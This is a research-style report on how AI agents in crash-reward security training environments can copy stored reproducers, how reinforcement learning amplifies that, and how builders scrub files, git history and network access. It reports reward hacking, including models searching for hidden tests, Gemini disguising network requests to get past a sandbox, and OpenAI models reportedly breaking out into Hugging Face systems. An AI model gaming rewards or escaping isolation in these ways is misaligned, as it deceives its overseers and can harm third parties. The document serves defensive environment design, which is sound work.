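The survey by Nong and colleagues cites two figures that seem to suggest stored reproducers are rare. One is that 70.2% of CVE patches contain no test files, and the other is the estimate mentioned earlier, that about four in five CVEs have no public reproducer. The figures come from two different studies, though the survey's wording could suggest they come from one.

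*PoCEvolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) started from 359,627 CVE records, found 31,935 that linked to a patch on GitHub, and retrieved the patches for 26,803 of them. About 30% of the patches changed a file with "test" or "tests" in its path, which the paper counted as including a test.

This rate is a rough guide to how often a fix includes a reproducer. A patch counts even if the developer only edited an existing test, which may have nothing to do with the crash. But the rule misses files in folders with other names, such as libzip's "regress", and tests that developers add in a later commit or another repository. The sample covers all programming languages, with JavaScript the largest group in 2025 and 2026, so the rate for C and C++ parsers could be quite different.

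OSS-Fuzz reruns the reproducer itself to confirm a fix, so its projects have less need to store the input for that purpose. Some developers may therefore skip the regression test, though others, such as HarfBuzz's, add it anyway.

The second figure is from Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*. They collected 470,921 reports containing reproducers or exploits from 13 platforms and searched them for 234,982 CVEs by CVE number. They found a match for 49,667 (21.1%), which leaves 78.9% without one. The true share of CVEs with a public reproducer is probably higher, because only 18.5% of the reports carried a CVE number. A published reproducer may also fail to run as described. When eight participants tried a sample of 150 vulnerabilities, they could reproduce only 42 directly.

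Nong and Cai found that public reproducers were similarly scarce in a narrower group, CVEs in open-source projects. Of 7,474 such CVEs, 73.0% had a patch but only 16.8% had a public reproducer.

The CVE figures are not very reassuring for someone building crash-reward environments, because builders mostly use the minority of bugs that have a reproducer. Every bug in ARVO has one by design. The risk of copying depends on how often a bug's reproducer, or another crashing input, is also among the files the model can read, which the CVE figures don't measure.

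Nong and Cai tested their system, PoVGen, against existing tools on 490 ARVO bugs. PoVGen reproduced 78.98% of the bugs when it had the patch, while the best fuzzer reproduced 50.20%, or 246 bugs. A fuzzer that starts from a project's official seed corpus runs the stored files before altering them, so it should succeed almost immediately if the corpus contains a working reproducer for the target bug. If the best fuzzer started from these corpora, its result suggests that about half of the bugs had no working reproducer in them.

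It is not evidence that the other half did. Fuzzers succeed mainly by altering inputs, and OSS-Fuzz found these bugs by fuzzing. The number of stored copies could be close to zero. The result also does not cover inputs outside the corpus, such as those in test folders or left in the container.

A working corpus probably contains few live reproducers, because many fuzzers stop at the first crash and a single crashing seed can end the run before the fuzzer tries anything new. In its integration guide, Google tells developers to fuzz a new harness briefly to make sure it doesn't crash instantly. Maintainers who want their fuzzer to work will usually remove a crashing file or fix the bug first. They have less incentive to do this for regression tests that no fuzzer uses, and the incentive doesn't apply when somebody later combines a corpus with older code.

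### Format examples, mutations and copies

Removing all sample files from an environment would stop agents from copying stored reproducers, but it would also make the task less realistic. Human researchers look at valid files to learn a format, and so do agents, as in the GraphicsMagick example. A valid font shows where the tables go and which lengths have to match. The agent still has to read the code, find the missing check and decide which field to change, which is the work a crash reward should encourage.

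A model that copies a stored reproducer skips the work of finding the vulnerability. This is true even if the model adds a few unused bytes to the end of the file or renames the variables in a JavaScript test, because those edits contribute nothing if the original already triggers the bug.

The hard cases are mutations, in which the model changes an old reproducer until it triggers a different bug. Researchers have found new bugs this way for years. *PatchFuzz* (2025) turns tests from past security patches into working inputs for fuzzing JavaScript engines. *Montage* (2020), a fuzzer guided by a neural language model, builds new test programs from pieces of old ones.

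The study behind *Montage* explains why this works. In ChakraCore, a Microsoft JavaScript engine, 26 of the 77 files patched for known vulnerabilities needed at least two security patches. A test for one bug therefore often exercises code that contains another. The study also compared exploits for these vulnerabilities with 2,038 regression tests from a version released a month before the first patch. After adjusting for variable names, an average of 95.9% of the code fragments in an exploit already appeared in the tests, and for 10 exploits all of the fragments did.

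The tests were older than the fixes for all of these bugs, so they can't have been written to test for those bugs. The overlap means that new exploits mostly combine familiar pieces of code in new ways, and that shared fragments are weak evidence of copying, at least for JavaScript.

If the stored file the model started from already crashes the program at the same place as the model's input, the model has copied a reproducer, however much it changed the rest. If it doesn't, the model's changes caused the new crash. For example, a model might read an earlier fix, notice that the developer checked one length field but forgot the next, and move the oversized value to the unchecked field. It has then found a variant of the bug, and there is a good case for rewarding that in full.

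A model that randomly alters 50 old reproducers until something crashes has found a bug, but mostly by fuzzing. This isn't a leak in the same sense as copying, since the answer was not in the files. Whether to reward it depends on what the builder wants to train. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* does not give the agent direct access to the graded program, because otherwise the score would depend on how long the agent could fuzz.

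Running a stored file unchanged to check for copying can miss cases where the model only repackages the file. Suppose a stored font contains every byte that matters for the target bug, but the harness expects four extra bytes at the start. The font won't crash the program until the model adds them. Adding them requires some understanding of the harness but none of the bug, so a builder who wants to train bug discovery should treat the result as a copy.

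## What reinforcement learning does with rewarded copying

A leaked reproducer in a benchmark inflates the score but doesn't change the model. In training, a reward for copying in one environment can change how the model behaves in all the others. The size of the effect depends on how often the model copies, how often copying works, and how hard the bugs are to find without copying.

### When copying pays

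A simple model of training treats copying as a single decision. In each rollout, the model copies with probability *p* and otherwise investigates the code. Copying earns the reward with probability *c* and investigating with probability *d*, so the expected reward is

*J* = *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Suppose that *p* depends on one adjustable number θ, called a logit, through *p* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶿ). Training moves θ in the direction that increases *J*, in proportion to the gradient

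∂*J*/∂θ = *p*(1 − *p*)(*c* − *d*).

The sign of *c* − *d* determines whether training makes copying more or less common. If copying works 90% of the time and investigating works 10% of the time, copying becomes more common, even though only investigating finds bugs. If the copied files usually fail, copying becomes less common.

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) measures how much a small change in the logit changes how often the model copies. It is 0.02 when the model copies in 2% of rollouts and 0.25 when it copies in half of them, so the shift speeds up as copying spreads. With small steps and constant *c* and *d*, raising copying from 2% to 4% takes almost half the training needed to raise it from 2% to 50%. A builder who reads a few rollouts early in training may see hardly any copying and conclude that the environments are fine.

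Real agents can search for a stored reproducer first and investigate if they find none. If a fraction *f* of the environments contains a working copy and investigation succeeds with probability *d*, this strategy succeeds with probability *f* + (1 − *f*)*d*, which is *f*(1 − *d*) higher than investigating alone. With copies in only 5% of environments and *d* at 20%, searching first raises the success rate from 20% to 24%. The gain is larger when the bugs are harder, because *d* is lower.

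This calculation ignores the compute used in the search, which seems to be small. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, attempts to exploit the grader used between 5% and 45% as many tokens as honest attempts at the same task. None of the exploit attempts earned a reward, though, and a shortcut that works might take more tokens.

### One copy in a group of eight

Many training runs use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), including those for earlier models in the GLM series from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. It compares rollouts within a group, as described in the first section, but in its standard form it also divides by the group's standard deviation. The *advantage* of rollout *i* is

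*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose one of eight rollouts copies a stored reproducer and succeeds, while the other seven investigate and fail. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The copying rollout gets an advantage of 0.875/0.331 = +2.65, and each of the others gets −0.125/0.331 = −0.38.

| Successes in a group of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
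|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | no failures |

The training software applies a rollout's advantage to every choice in it, so the model becomes more likely to list the test folder and run each file, and slightly less likely to do what the other seven rollouts did. This happens even if one of those seven did most of the work by finding the vulnerable function and building a valid file with only one field wrong.

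Without the leak, all eight rollouts would have failed and every advantage would have been zero, so the model would have learned nothing from the environment, including how to copy. Dividing by the standard deviation reinforces copying more strongly on hard bugs, because a lone success gets the largest advantage. Once seven of the eight rollouts copy, the one that still investigates and fails gets an advantage of −2.65.

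If all eight rollouts copy, every reward is 1 and every advantage is zero, so training on the environment neither teaches the model anything nor weakens its copying habit. The same happens if some rollouts copy and the rest find the bug honestly, since all of them earn the same reward. On a training dashboard, such an environment looks like one the model has mastered. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated judges that examine groups with no successes for broken environments, and other judges that check whether passing solutions exploited gaps in the tests. For crash rewards, the second check is as important for groups in which every rollout succeeds as for any other group.

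### Habits and memorized answers

Searching for crash files works in many projects. The commands that list a test folder and run each file through a harness are nearly the same for HarfBuzz as for libzip, so rewarding them in one environment makes them more likely in both. Recalling the 17 bytes that crash GraphicsMagick doesn't transfer this way, though rewarding it may still encourage the model to try recalling a crash input before reading the code.

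*CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) shows how readily such habits spread. It trained smaller models on the transcripts of GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model that edited and tested its code in a single command in 51% of its turns. On bugs outside its training set, a 12-billion-parameter model did this in 7% of its turns before training and 55% afterwards. This habit is harmless, but a habit of trying every file in the test folder should spread in the same way.

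*Reward hacking* means earning a reward without doing the intended task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which models trained on harmless shortcuts went on to use new ones and sometimes did unrelated harmful things. Whether copying reproducers has such wide effects is an open question. A model that tries a test file may not be breaking any rule, since nobody told it the file was off limits.

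Repeated training on the same environment can also make a model memorize a crash input when nothing leaked. Suppose a bug is new, the files contain no reproducer, and in one rollout the model works out a 17-byte input that crashes the program by investigating the code. The update makes every choice in that rollout more likely, including the bytes of the input. When the environment comes up again, the model gets the same code and task description and may write its earlier answer without investigating.

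Small increases in the probability of each correct byte can greatly raise the chance of copying a whole input. If each byte is one token and training raises the average probability of the correct byte from 50% to 90%, the chance of writing all 17 bytes correctly rises from about 1 in 131,000 to 1 in 6. Longer inputs are safer, for the reasons given in the section on recall. Training also stops reinforcing copying once every rollout succeeds, because the advantages are then zero.

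A rising success rate on repeated environments can mean that the model is getting better at finding bugs or that it is remembering its own answers. Testing it on environments it has not seen distinguishes the two. Choosing bugs disclosed after the knowledge cutoff doesn't stop the model from remembering its answers, because each bug is new to it only the first time it trains on that bug. The supply of newly found bugs limits how often a builder can replace the used ones.

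### Copying in actual training runs

Developers have seen models learn to copy during reinforcement learning, although the published cases involve ordinary programming tasks rather than crash rewards. The clearest case is GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu AI. According to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*, the company reported that during training the model searched the file system for hidden evaluation files, downloaded solutions from GitHub, and chained commands to find secret test cases and feed them into its solution script. It did this more often than its predecessor, and Zhipu AI responded with a rule-based filter followed by a language model that judges suspicious actions.

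A seed corpus is easier to use than these hidden files. It is usually in plain view, and the model has a legitimate reason to read it, so a filter that detects access to protected files would not flag this.

The released GLM-5.2 still sometimes looks for answers. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) tested models on tasks where a folder called admin contained a solution and the held-out tests. In the prompt setting with the most cheating, GLM-5.2 used the solution or the tests in 40 of 89 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 30 of 87. When the prompt forbade reading the folder's contents, GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In one such run, GLM-5.2 reasoned that the rule banned reading the files but not running them. This kind of test can't show which part of training produced the behaviour.

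*Maco-RL* (2026) reports shortcuts that are closer to stored reproducers. In early training runs, models took fixes from git history and copied finished code from a build folder, much as an agent could unpack a seed-corpus archive that a build script had made. The same kinds of copying appeared in training tasks and in two separate benchmarks, which is consistent with a learned habit but also with a model that had always copied when it could. *MiMo-V2.6* describes agents that downloaded the latest version of a project to find the published fix, and notes that training can reinforce this without improving the model's ability to repair code.

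The best evidence that reinforcement learning increases such behaviour comes from *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. It compared the related models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero on identical tasks and found substantially more reward hacking in R1-Zero, which was trained mainly by reinforcement learning. The models also differ in other parts of their training, so the comparison supports the claim but does not isolate reinforcement learning as the cause.

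Cases in smaller runs are less informative. *Tmax* (2026) found two clear examples, both of which scored zero, in a light check of a 9-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning. In one, the model took a secret key directly from a cipher program's internal data, called this cheating in its reasoning, and submitted the result anyway.

A builder can penalize a detected copy or remove it from training. *Steering RL Training* reports that penalizing hacked rollouts reduced reward hacking more than screening them out did. The model of copying above may explain this. A penalty gives copying a lower reward than investigating, which lowers *p*. Removing the copied rollouts leaves the model to learn only from the investigations, so *p* stays roughly where it was. However, penalties did more damage to coding performance when the monitor was inaccurate, and some models learned to exploit the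 monitor's flaws.

### Imitating successful attempts

Many security models instead learn by imitation, through supervised fine-tuning. A stronger *teacher* model attempts the tasks, the builder keeps the successful transcripts and discards the rest, and training makes the *student* model more likely to reproduce the kept transcripts token by token. This method doesn't use advantages.

Filtering by success still favours copying. If the teacher copies with probability *p*, the share of copied solutions among the transcripts that the builder keeps is

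*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

With *p* = 5%, *c* = 90% and *d* = 10%, copying makes up 32% of the training data. For the group of eight described earlier, it makes up all of the data. But the effect is limited to one round, because the student learns from a fixed set of transcripts. In reinforcement learning, the model generates new rollouts after each update, so a small increase in copying leads to more copied successes, which increase copying further.

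Imitation is probably more likely than reinforcement learning to make a model memorize particular inputs. A crash reward gives the model one number for a whole rollout, while a transcript gives it a correct answer for every token, including the bytes of the crashing input. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) trained three open models by imitation on 164,269 transcripts, with full weight on the teacher's tool calls and final answers and a weight of 0.8 on its reasoning. If the teacher writes a reproducer in a tool call, training therefore puts more weight on its bytes than on the reasoning behind them. Each environment contributed up to three transcripts and training made three passes over the data, so a student could see a solution to the same bug nine times.

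Li and colleagues had a language model audit the transcripts for leaks and reward hacking. It counted an answer as leaked only if it came from git or the network, and counted reward hacking only if the agent modified or bypassed the grader. An agent that submitted a crashing file from the project's test folder would meet neither definition. The audit also recorded when an agent claimed to recall a task, but such a claim did not lead to automatic rejection.

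### Separating training bugs from test bugs

Memorized inputs can also raise a trained model's test score if the same bugs appear in training and in the test. This is a particular concern with OSS-Fuzz because many datasets and benchmarks draw on the same few hundred projects. Two further works on improving security agents handle the separation of training and test bugs differently. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a model on patching tasks built automatically from CVE entries. *SELFOP* (Ullah, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) left the model's weights unchanged and had the model revise a set of written instructions after each batch of tasks.

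| Work | Training tasks | Test tasks | How they are kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 69,854 environments from CVE records, plus other tasks | CyberGym and hacking puzzles | Benchmark repositories removed from ordinary coding tasks; no such step described for CVE tasks |
| Lbath and colleagues | 1,034 bugs injected into 80 OSS-Fuzz projects | SEC-bench and PatchEval | Newly made bugs; no exclusion of shared projects described |
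| Luo and colleagues | 770 CVEs from PatchEval's training set and 300 others | LiveCVEBench, PatchEval and Terminal-Bench | The 300 others overlap with no test set |
| Ullah and colleagues | 224 CyberGym tasks | 80 other CyberGym tasks | Random selection |

The results of Li and colleagues are the hardest to interpret. Their training raised one model's CyberGym score from 9.75% to 51.29%. Some OSS-Fuzz bugs also have CVE numbers, so the training environments may include bugs from the test. In a sample of 200 tasks, the agent submitted more than one input on 3.5% of tasks after training, down from 24.5% before. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to better-targeted inputs, but a model that had memorized the right input would also need fewer attempts. Repeating the training without any CyberGym bugs would show how much of the gain remains.

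Injected bugs avoid most of this problem, because a bug that Lbath and colleagues created themselves has no published reproducer. The student may still benefit from knowing a project's code if the project is also in SEC-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in C and C++ projects. That can't explain all the improvement, because every student also did better on PatchEval, which uses Go, JavaScript and Python. However, these tests measure patching, so they provide little evidence of whether the students would copy a crash input.

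Luo and colleagues split their data by CVE, which keeps a model from seeing the exact test bug but not from knowing the project. Their analysis suggests that knowing the project helps. Qwen3-Coder took an average of 10.3 steps to make its first successful edit on bugs published after its release, compared with 6.4 on older bugs. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to less familiar code, not to memorized patches.

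Ullah and colleagues drew their training and test tasks at random from the same benchmark, CyberGym. It has about eight tasks per project, and for a test task from a project of that size, there is roughly a two-thirds chance that at least one training task comes from the same project. This overlap matters less than it would for a trained model, because anyone can read the instructions the method produces and check them for memorized inputs. The selected instructions are mostly general procedures, such as running a candidate twice before submitting it. With instructions produced this way, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate rose from 38% to 55%.

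In one of their training tasks, the agent had to trigger a bug in curl and submitted what was effectively a copy of the project's regression test, which did not crash the program. The method's analysis of the failure led to a new instruction to use existing regression tests only to learn the format and not to submit them. If the test had crashed the program, the agent would have received full credit for copying it, and the same method could have recorded trying regression tests as a strength.

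## Removing reproducers from files, history and network access

The most direct way to stop a model from copying reproducers is *scrubbing*, which means removing them and anything that points to them before the model sees the environment. A reproducer may be in the project's files, in its version history or on the internet, and blocking one of these sources leaves the others available. Scrubbing does not affect what a model has already memorized. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit of their own safeguards in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a repaired benchmark of programming tasks from real projects.

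### Deleting what the builder knows about

A builder who starts from a bug report usually has the reference reproducer, and the obvious first step is to delete it. The builder has to remove the report too, because it names the crash type and the functions involved. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* also removes build commands that could identify the crash and gives each bug a neutral name such as avro-03, since a descriptive name might reveal the vulnerable function.

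The grader's own files are easy to overlook. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, recreated a mistake from an early version of their setup that let the agent read a folder containing both task instructions and grading data. On a PHP bug, the agent opened a configuration file that gave the location of the official patch, then made edits identical to that patch. The remedy is to give the agent a separate folder with only the files it is meant to see. In a crash-reward environment, the most important file to keep out of that folder is the reference reproducer.

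Version history can reveal a crash input even when the current files don't. Git stores every committed version of every file, so if a builder checks out the right version but keeps the full history, the model can read later commits, including the fix and any regression test added with it. The condition *a* ≤ *s* < *f* from the section on stored reproducers no longer applies, because the model isn't limited to the files in the snapshot. Git also keeps deleted files, such as a crashing seed that a maintainer removed so that the fuzzer could run.

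Removing only the later commits may not be enough. Le and colleagues gave an agent a bug to fix in bluemonday, a Go library that strips dangerous code from web pages, and left the project's history in place. The bug description mentioned an earlier issue, number 56. The agent searched the history for that number, found an older commit that made the same change as the official fix, and followed it almost line for line. A human developer investigating a recurring bug would probably have done the same. If an agent is instead rewarded for causing a crash, it could find an old commit containing a reproducer that works again.

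Le and colleagues' normal setup deletes the history and starts a new repository with a single commit, so the agent can still use git to track its own changes. The builder has to do this for every copy of the project. PatchAgent, a system for repairing vulnerabilities, removes the history from the copy it patches but not from the copy its agent reads. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes moving the original history to a hidden folder in the container and restoring it for grading. An agent that searched the whole file system might find that folder, so keeping the history outside the container is safer.

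### Running every stored file

These deletions don't remove reproducers that the builder doesn't know about, such as an old test file that still works. A builder could find many of them by running every file through the graded harness in advance. The following procedure is a proposal and doesn't come from a published environment:

1. List every file that the model could read, including those outside the source folder, and unpack archives such as zipped seed corpora.
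2. Run each file three times through the harness and sanitizer build that the grader uses.
3. Move any file that crashes the program at least once to storage outside the environment, and record its crash signature.
4. Rebuild the project and repeat the check, because a build script may have made new copies.
5. Run the reference reproducer from outside the environment to confirm that the target bug is still there.

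The check takes little compute. Running each of 1,811 files three times, at 0.05 seconds per run, takes about 4.5 minutes on one processor core. A thousand environments of that size would need about 75 core-hours.

The check can take longer when a project has several harnesses. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for automated systems that find and fix vulnerabilities, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Projects in the final had between one and 55 harnesses. If a grader accepts crashes from any of 55 harnesses, checking the same 1,811 files takes about four hours. Files that make the program hang also slow the check. Twenty files that each hit a 25-second timeout three times would add 25 minutes.

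Repeated runs catch some intermittent crashes, but a file that crashes the program 30% of the time still has a 34% chance (0.7³) of passing three runs without a crash. A model that can submit the file many times will probably get it to crash. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* makes this harder by counting an input only if it crashes in all three runs with the same signature. The intermittent file would crash in all three runs in about 3% of submissions.

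The check's bigger weakness is that it finds only complete inputs in the format the harness expects. For example, the 17 bytes that crash GraphicsMagick would fit on one line of a C test file as an array of hexadecimal numbers. The harness would reject the test file as an invalid image, but a model could turn the array into a working image with one command.

A file may also need to be wrapped in another format before it causes a crash. *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025), by the AI Cyber Challenge finalist Theori, describes a crash in the database engine SQLite, where the harness runs SQL queries. The crashing query contains a malformed zip file as a hexadecimal string. If the project's tests had included that zip file on its own, the harness would have failed to parse it as SQL, but the model would only have had to put it into a query to cause the crash.

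Other tests build an input from fragments or generate it with a script. In the AI Cyber Challenge, six of the seven finalist teams used language models to create seeds, and all six had the models write Python scripts that produce the inputs instead of writing the bytes directly. Such scripts may become more common in ordinary projects as developers use models to write tests.

Running the project's own tests with a sanitizer would catch many of these cases, because the tests assemble the inputs themselves. A test that crashes the program contains a reproducer in some form. This method requires a sanitizer build of the test programs, and the projects in the AI Cyber Challenge took between 16 seconds and eight minutes to build. A builder could also decode long hexadecimal strings and number arrays, then run the results through the harness. Both methods would miss an input in an unusual encoding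 that no active test uses.

### Cutting off the network

Blocking network access matters even more for crash rewards than for code repair, because the reproducer itself can be downloaded from bug trackers. A model with internet access may be able to find it with only the issue number or a search for the function named in the task.

Agents that have network access readily use it. Le and colleagues ran Claude Code with its default web tools on a bug in xz, a Go compression package. After reading the description, the agent made four web requests, and the fourth retrieved the official fix. Turning off the web tools doesn't prevent this, because an agent with a shell can download files with ordinary commands. The Center for AI Safety blocks five GitHub addresses, but this leaves mirrors and package servers reachable. A package server can expose a reproducer if a later release of the project includes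 the regression test.

A safer approach is to block all network access by default. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* runs each shell command in its own network namespace, a Linux feature that here leaves the command with no network connections. Dan and colleagues allow connections only to the server that runs the model, and turn off web tools that operate outside the sandbox (the agent's isolated workspace). With the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs, and in 25 it downloaded the repository of the project it was working on. With the network restricted, Gemini disguised a request to a package server as traffic to the permitted address, but the sandbox blocked it.

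Blocking the network can lead a model to take other shortcuts. When agents could not download a missing package, some forged one by editing the local package cache or inventing a version of the package. The forgeries passed in the agent's own sandbox but failed when Dan and colleagues applied the patch to a fresh container. The crash oracle described in the first section avoids this problem because it takes only the input file from the agent.

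A model that is good at finding vulnerabilities may also attack the isolation. Rajendhran, in *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, describes an incident that OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed. OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems to get the solutions.

### What existing environments remove

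*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* is the closest published example of this procedure for crash inputs. It removes the reference reproducer, the history and network access, and keeps the compiled harness program and grading settings in a folder the model cannot read. It doesn't mention checking the project's own tests or seed corpora, so a model might still earn points from stored files like HarfBuzz's.

Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) has a track of 60 tasks in which the agent gets the source code and the compiled fuzz target, but no crash input or description of the bug. For version 1.1, Vals AI reran the models in offline sandboxes with a stricter grader that starts from a clean environment. The agent has its own copy of the program, so it could still try every stored file on it without submitting any. Vals AI warns that the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. The grader and the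 set of patching tasks changed along with network access, so a difference in overall scores would not show how much agents had been looking up online.

The organizers of the AI Cyber Challenge limited commit history from the start. Each semifinal project came with fewer than 100 commits, according to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025). In the final, Theori's system received the code without any commit history, and lkmidas (2025), another participant, describes one archive of source code and another with the OSS-Fuzz build tools. *ATLANTIS* (2025) reports that the systems had no internet access during the rounds, except to approved language models and the resources needed for building.

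The organizers did not remove everything that could contain a crash input. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) allows the tests for a challenge to include all of the project's existing public tests. Five of the seven finalist teams also brought seed corpora collected from OSS-Fuzz, GitHub and other public sources, according to Zhang and colleagues. Most of the bugs were new ones the organizers had written by hand, so old reproducers were much less useful. In a training environment built on real bugs, a corpus that comes with the model's fuzzing tools could contain an input that triggers the target bug, so the builder should run those files through the harness as well.

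Many older datasets have none of these protections. Le and colleagues surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets used for vulnerability repair. Six, including ARVO and SEC-bench, kept the full history, and none enforced network isolation. The missing protections mattered less when researchers used ARVO to test conventional repair tools, which don't search the history for answers. A builder who gives an ARVO container to a language model has to add them first.

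### How much scrubbing changes scores

The best measurements come from the original SWE-Bench Pro, which Dan and colleagues repaired. Its public containers included later commits, so agents could read the fix. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) compared scores with and without those commits. Removing them lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.45% to 50.58%, Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 3.66 points and GPT-5.4's by 3.32 points. Other models' scores changed little.

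Opus 4.6 used one particular git command to display the fixing commit in 4.67% of tasks, less than its 6.87-point drop in score. It may have displayed fixes with other commands, and scores also vary between runs. GPT-5.4 used the same command in 5.33% of tasks but lost fewer points, perhaps because it could solve some of those tasks anyway.

The leaked commits helped models much more when the instructions included inspecting the git history, raising Qwen3.6 27B's score by 17.13% over the cleaned version and Qwen3-Coder Next's by 21.12%. These figures are more worrying for training than the smaller drops above, because a model that rarely checks the history at first could score much higher by learning to do so. Reinforcement learning would reward it each time it found the fix.

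Network access also had a large effect. Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, which shows that a model may copy an answer it could have worked out. It failed the other 114, so counting passes had overstated what it could do. Dan and colleagues also cite a separate repair of the benchmark in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures, while 15 failures became passes.

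A smaller audit by Rajendhran, whose company sells custom coding benchmarks, found that agents retrieved the reference solution in 49 of 339 attempts. They reused it directly in 32 of these and consulted it in 17. After the company removed later commits and blocked GitHub, the top-ranked combination of agent and model dropped to eighth place. The benchmark has only ten tasks, so chance may account for part of the change.

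All these results come from code repair or feature writing, where the leaked commit is the answer. In a crash-reward environment, a leaked fix shows where the bug is, but the model still has to build an input that triggers it. In CyberGym, giving GPT-4.1 the patch and the fixed code raised its success rate by only four points. A later commit will therefore probably help less on average, but if it includes a regression test with the reproducer, the model has the full answer.

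Stored reproducers matter more in crash-reward environments than in repair benchmarks. Le and colleagues tested an agent's repair of 25 C and C++ bugs with and without the crashing input, and its patches stopped the crash in 92% of cases either way. The agent already had a stack trace, so the input added little. Repair benchmarks therefore have little reason to remove the reproducer, but in a crash-reward environment a model can earn the full reward by submitting it.

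Agents take answers from history and the network when they can, and some models do it far more than others, so a builder can't assume that an environment is safe because one model ignored the leak. The size of the effect for crash inputs is unknown. A simple way to measure it would be to run the same model on the same bugs with and without the stored files that crash the program.

### What the model loses

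Deleting all tests and corpora is simpler than checking each file, but it also removes format examples that a human researcher would have. In one of Theori's traces, an agent was trying to trigger a bug in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program. It decided that writing a connection's opening message by hand would be complicated, so it looked for malformed test cases to modify. It found none but still produced a crashing input after about 40 minutes, for $4.25.

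Deleting the corpora also hinders an agent that uses a fuzzer. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (Desai, Shafiuzzaman et al., 2026) lists high-quality seed corpora among what fuzzers need to be effective. Without them, the fuzzer may spend most of its time on files that the program rejects immediately.

Removing only the files that crash the program avoids most of this loss. The agent can learn the format from a valid font as well as from a malformed one, and old reproducers that no longer crash the program can stay as examples of past bugs. If the builder removes three files out of a thousand, the agent loses very little. The main exception is a project that needs one of the removed files to build or run its tests. The builder can then replace that file with a harmless one of the same name.

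History is harder to replace, because earlier fixes can help a researcher find similar mistakes elsewhere. Rajendhran keeps the commits from before the starting point and removes everything later, so that the tasks stay close to real engineering. If a model is rewarded for causing crashes, the commits that remain may still contain old crash inputs. A builder could keep the earlier changes to source code and remove test files from the history, but would have to rewrite every commit that contains those files. Replacing the history with a single commit makes the repository easier to check, and most of what a model learns from reading code doesn't depend on the history.

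Losing internet access seems to matter least. Theori reports that large models can answer questions about standard protocols without searching. For an obscure format, the builder can put the specification in the container.

### Leaving the files but withholding the reward

Instead of deleting crashing files, a builder can leave them in place and make them worthless. The builder runs every stored file before training and records the set *K* of crash signatures they produce. If σ(*x*) is the signature of a submitted input *x*, the reward is

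*R*(*x*) = 1 if *x* crashes the program and σ(*x*) is not in *K*, and 0 otherwise.

During each run, *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* keeps a set of the signatures that the model has produced, and a repeated signature earns nothing. The set starts empty, but a builder could start it with *K* so that the signatures in *K* also earn nothing.

This approach can teach a model that copying fails, which deletion can't do because it leaves nothing to copy. In the model of training from the previous section, copying becomes less common when it succeeds less often than investigating. If the files stay but no longer work, a model that tries them wastes part of its attempt and has to investigate anyway.

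The rule works only when the model may look for any bug. If the task is to reproduce one described bug and a stored file triggers it, the bug's signature is in *K*, so the grader rejects most correct answers along with the copied one. The builder then has to delete the file.

Even in an open search, the rule can reject a new bug. Suppose a stored image triggers the LOOP bug in GraphicsMagick, and the same function, ReadMNGImage, also fails to check the length of a second type of chunk. A model reads the code, finds the second flaw and writes an image that triggers it. Both images cause a heap-buffer-overflow in ReadMNGImage, reached through the same calling functions, so their signatures are identical. The model therefore gets no reward for a bug it found by reading the code. If other rollouts in its group succeed, training makes the model less likely to investigate code this way.

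Adding line numbers to the signature would separate the two bugs. But the added detail makes it easier to earn a reward for an old bug by changing a stored file so that the same flaw causes a crash a few lines later. Signatures that use only function names can also be exploited this way, because one flaw may be reachable through several functions.

The same input can also produce different signatures. In *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1*, a model twice submitted the same 150,032-byte file, which crashed ImageMagick through endless recursion. The first submission produced the same signature in all three runs, while the second produced two different ones. If *K* contains only one of a file's possible signatures, an unchanged copy may still earn a reward.

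| What the model submits | If the builder deletes crashing files | If the builder excludes their signatures |
|---|---|---|
| An unchanged stored file | The file is gone | Usually no reward |
| A stored file altered to reach the same flaw another way | The file is gone | May earn a reward |
| A new bug with the same signature | Reward | No reward |
| A new bug with a different signature | Reward | Reward |

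If a builder has fixes for the stored crashes, a more reliable test is to apply them to a second copy of the program and reward an input only if it crashes that copy too. In the GraphicsMagick example, once the LOOP bug was fixed, the stored image would no longer crash the program, but the new one still would. This test takes more work because each fix has to fit the program version in the environment, and an incomplete fix would let some altered copies of the stored inputs through.

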